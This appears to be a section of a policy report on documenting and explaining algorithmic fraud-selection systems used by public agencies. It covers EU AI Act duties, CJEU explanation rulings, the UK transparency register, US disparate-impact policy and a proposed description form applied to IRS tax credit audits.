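The EU's AI Act requires the provider of any system it classes as high-risk (the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep technical documentation that states "what the system is designed to optimise for". *Annex IV*, which lists what the documentation must contain, also requires the system's intended purpose, how its training data was labelled, its accuracy for particular groups, any potentially discriminatory impacts, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate.

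For a model that predicts overpayments, a proper answer would name the target variable and probably the loss function. But the requirement covers the system's design and applies to the provider. The agency that uses the system often sets the quota and decides how to judge the results, and the list doesn't clearly require disclosure of either. A vendor could fully document a model like the Dutch childcare one without mentioning that staff check the 100 highest scores each month.

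The duty also doesn't cover some systems. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the high-risk class includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. That should cover the French score, though the fund might argue that choosing whom to inspect is not the same as evaluating eligibility. Tax audit systems are less clearly covered, because a passage of the Act reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu says that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. And since the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, it probably excludes a points table written by hand, like the one for Dutch student grants, and a formula like Robodebt's.

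Few people will see the documentation. National authorities can obtain it by giving reasons for their request, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 21* requires them to keep it confidential. Equality bodies can ask for it through the authority that enforces the Act. The public gets a database instead, which the European Commission's *Article 71* opens to everyone with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires a provider's entry to give the system's intended purpose and a "basic and concise description" of its inputs and operating logic. Public authorities that use the system add summaries of their fundamental rights and privacy assessments. The entry does not have to state what the system is designed to optimise for, so a reader might learn that a model uses income and household size to "support correct payment" and still not know whether it predicts underpayments.

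This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for this class of system because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The current French score has been in use since January 2026, so the fund may not have to document it in this way until 2030.

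Under a change in the same regulation that already applies, agencies that use high-risk systems, and not only the developers, may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to look for bias, if no other data would do and they delete the data afterwards. A lack of such data delayed the audit of the Dutch student grant checks. But agencies don't have to do this, so one that would rather not know about a disparity can still avoid measuring it.

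### The right to an explanation

People affected by a decision have a separate right under EU privacy law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, said its method was a trade secret. The little information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

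The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

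This is useful to someone who wants to contest a decision, but it reveals little about a system's objective. If DUO had owed such an explanation to a 19-year-old student in higher professional education who lived within a kilometre of home, it could have said that the student scored 95 and would have scored 25 by living 20 to 50 km from home. The explanation would have been clear and correct, but the student would not have learned from it that DUO visited people with a non-European background far more often than others.

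The right is also guaranteed only for decisions based solely on automated processing, and in most of the seven cases an official made the final decision. But the same court ruled in *SCHUFA* (2023) that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This is why the French dispute over how closely inspectors follow their ranked list matters.

### An entry in the British register

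Britain has a public register of algorithmic tools. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central government departments, with some exemptions, to publish entries, and *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* limits this requirement to tools that significantly influence decisions with public impact. The entry for the model that checks advances on Universal Credit is a fair test of what an outsider can learn from such a register.

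The entry only partly identifies the target because it does not specify which past outcome the model learned to predict. It describes the selection rule even more vaguely, with no threshold or quota, and DWP withheld the number of referrals.

The performance measure, a comparison with a random sample, is the clearest of the three. DWP will retrain the model if its performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. In the entry, DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud on advances, and with "measurable savings", but does not give their size. Its estimate of fraud and error for 2024–25 ranges from £0 to £60 million, so it is hard to know how much there was left to save.

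DWP withheld 17 answers under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. The withheld answers include the description of the training data and the model's name and version number. The argument for secrecy is at least understandable for the training data description, but not for the name and version number.

### The American position

US federal policy has moved away from examining unequal outcomes. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is roughly what European law calls indirect discrimination. That December the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funding. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact under a law that Congress amended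 in 1991. But federal agencies now have less reason to measure a gap like the one in tax credit audits.

### A form of description

A useful description describes each layer of a system separately and gives the evidence for it. The form below has a line for each of the five layers, followed by lines for the effective objective, the people selected and the people wrongly selected. The entries describe audits of tax credit claimants for 2014, though some of the evidence about IRS procedures comes from later years.

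| Line | US tax credit audits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Find people who may not be eligible for the credit | Good: official documents, though the division had no established objectives for selection |
| Target variable | Whether an audit would change the return, scored after rules had flagged mostly doubtful claims about children | Good: officials' accounts to government auditors |
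| Loss function | Unknown | None |
| Selection rule | An automated program flags and scores returns; the IRS audits about 1.45% of claimants | Good for the rate, none for the cut-off |
| Performance measure | Share of audits that change nothing, with unanswered letters counted as changes | Good: government auditors |
| Effective objective | Overclaimed credits, more than total unpaid tax | Fairly strong: actual audits follow predicted overclaims much more closely |
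| Who is selected | 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others, by the lower estimate | Strong that a gap exists; its size depends on estimates of race |
| Who is wrongly selected | Unknown for the real system. A simulated model picked 2.24% of the Black claimants, and 0.89% of the others, whom perfect prediction would have left alone | Moderate: the IRS's own model is different |

The last line depends on the target. "Wrongly selected" here means that a claimant was not among those with the largest overclaimed credits, so some of these people did make errors. Someone who thinks the IRS should pursue all unpaid tax equally would count many more selections as wrong. Nobody has published how many claimants were entitled to the credit but lost it because they never answered a letter, so the line leaves them out.

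Entries marked "unknown" should stay in the form so that readers know what to ask for and writers don't fill the gaps with guesses about motives. Some systems need another line. The Dutch childcare model, for example, would look fairly harmless in the form without a line explaining that a parent could have to repay the entire benefit over a small error.

Few readers want a table, so the form must also make sense when shortened to a couple of sentences, as in this example: "For 2014, the IRS chose tax credit claimants for audit mainly by looking for overclaimed credits. It did not use race, but it audited Black claimants at about three times the rate of others, and simulations suggest that more than half of this gap would have remained even if it had predicted overclaims perfectly."

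### What each party is in a position to say

An operator knows the system's design, so it can write the first five lines of the description with authority. In 2014 the IRS could truthfully have said that race was not an input, but not that its audits fell equally on Black and other taxpayers, because it had not measured this. Operators are often the only people who know which figure managers watch, and in the cases here they seldom volunteered it.

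An auditor with the records can re-run the selection using a different ranking and report what would have changed. For example, the IRS would have audited Black claimants at less than half the rate of others if it had ranked the same returns by total unpaid tax. Re-running a selection doesn't show what anyone intended, so an auditor who wants to establish intent needs evidence like the Robodebt emails.

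Members of the public usually see only outcomes, and often a skewed sample of them. In the Dutch student grant case, journalists first reported that 98% of some lawyers' clients had a migration background. Later official totals for 2014 showed that students with a non-European background made up 63% of those DUO visited and 86% of those it concluded had misused the grant. The groups aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect a higher share among students with lawyers, since they mostly come from those DUO had accused. In 2023 it would have been right to report the 98% as a figure about those lawyers' clients that needed explaining, but wrong to report that DUO's algorithm selected students by ethnicity. Most of the disparity turned out to arise after the algorithm had run.

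### Rewriting faulty sentences

| Faulty sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|
| The system is race-blind, so it is neutral. | The IRS does not use race to choose returns, but it audited Black claimants at about three times the rate of others. |
| The algorithm targets Black taxpayers. | The IRS looked for overclaimed credits, and as a result audited Black claimants more often. |
| The model is three times as good at finding fraud. | Officials refuse the model's referrals about three times as often as requests picked at random. |
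| A human makes every decision. | Staff decide whether to pay, but the model's score largely determines whose request they examine. |

The word "so" in the first sentence is wrong, because the other inputs may still reveal race. An operator can measure how much they reveal by training a second model to predict the trait from those inputs, as Ceccon and colleagues do. They score the second model by how often it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator who wants credit for leaving out race could publish that number. It would still need to publish the selection rates, because the inputs can contain information about race that the model doesn't use. Even a result of 0.5 wouldn't rule out the fault in the hospital care model, which gave the same score to patients who were not equally ill.

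"Targets" in the second sentence could mean that the IRS picked people for being Black, or that most of the people it audited were Black. The evidence contradicts the first meaning and doesn't support the second, since Black taxpayers are a minority of those audited even at three times the audit rate of other taxpayers.

A description can also mislead by making the system the subject of the sentence. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that when an AI system makes decisions, an organisation has decided to use it for that task. In one of his examples, a British medical school in the 1980s trained a program on its own past admissions, and the program marked down women and people with an immigrant background. "The school automated its earlier discrimination" is a more complete description than "The program discriminated", which is true but leaves out the staff whose decisions the program copied.

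A carefully worded description can still be harsh. The sentence "Officials kept using averages after tribunal members had ruled that averages could not prove a debt" is more damaging to the people who ran Robodebt than calling the algorithm cruel, because readers can check each part of it.

### Does disclosure help cheats?

Disclosing the criteria sometimes does help people cheat. A 19-year-old in lower vocational education who knew DUO's points table could have registered with a friend 30 km from home instead of an aunt around the corner, cutting the score from 114 to 30, well under the cut-off of 60. But the same student could hardly have faked being 25 or attending university. Keeping the age and education criteria secret did little to stop cheating, and it made it harder for anyone to ask what evidence supported them.

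Publishing the target carries some risk too. Anyone who knows that an agency concentrates on overclaimed credits can work out that hiding business income is safer. The best protection is to check some people at random, so that no kind of cheating is safe. Random checks also supply the evidence that several of these cases lacked. Publishing the performance measure and the selection rates by group helps cheats very little.

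Operators could reasonably publish the target, the type of selection rule, the performance measure and the results by group, and show exact thresholds and easily faked inputs only to regulators and courts. This resembles what the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered for trade secrets. The French fund has gone further by publishing its weights. If the fund repeats its random checks in a few years, it could see whether the errors the score is meant to detect have become more or less common among people ranked as low-risk. That would be better evidence than anyone has offered so far.

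### Does a long description hide responsibility?

An eight-line description lets everyone involved blame a different line. The vendor can say the client wanted costs predicted, the client can say it bought a finished product, and the manager can say the quota came from the budget. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that organisations often deploy systems after other people have made many of the important choices, so some of these excuses will be true.

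It would be better to add to each line who made the choice and when, because reducing the description to "the algorithm got it wrong" would excuse everyone involved. The European Commission's list already requires the responsible people to date and sign test reports, but it doesn't require anyone to sign for what the system optimises. In the Robodebt case, investigators could hold one official to account partly because they knew who had ordered the change to the Cabinet proposal on 27 February 2015. For the American audits, the entry beside the target might have to read "no record of a decision". The IRS would still be responsible for the choice, and taxpayers would know that nobody had been asked to defend it.
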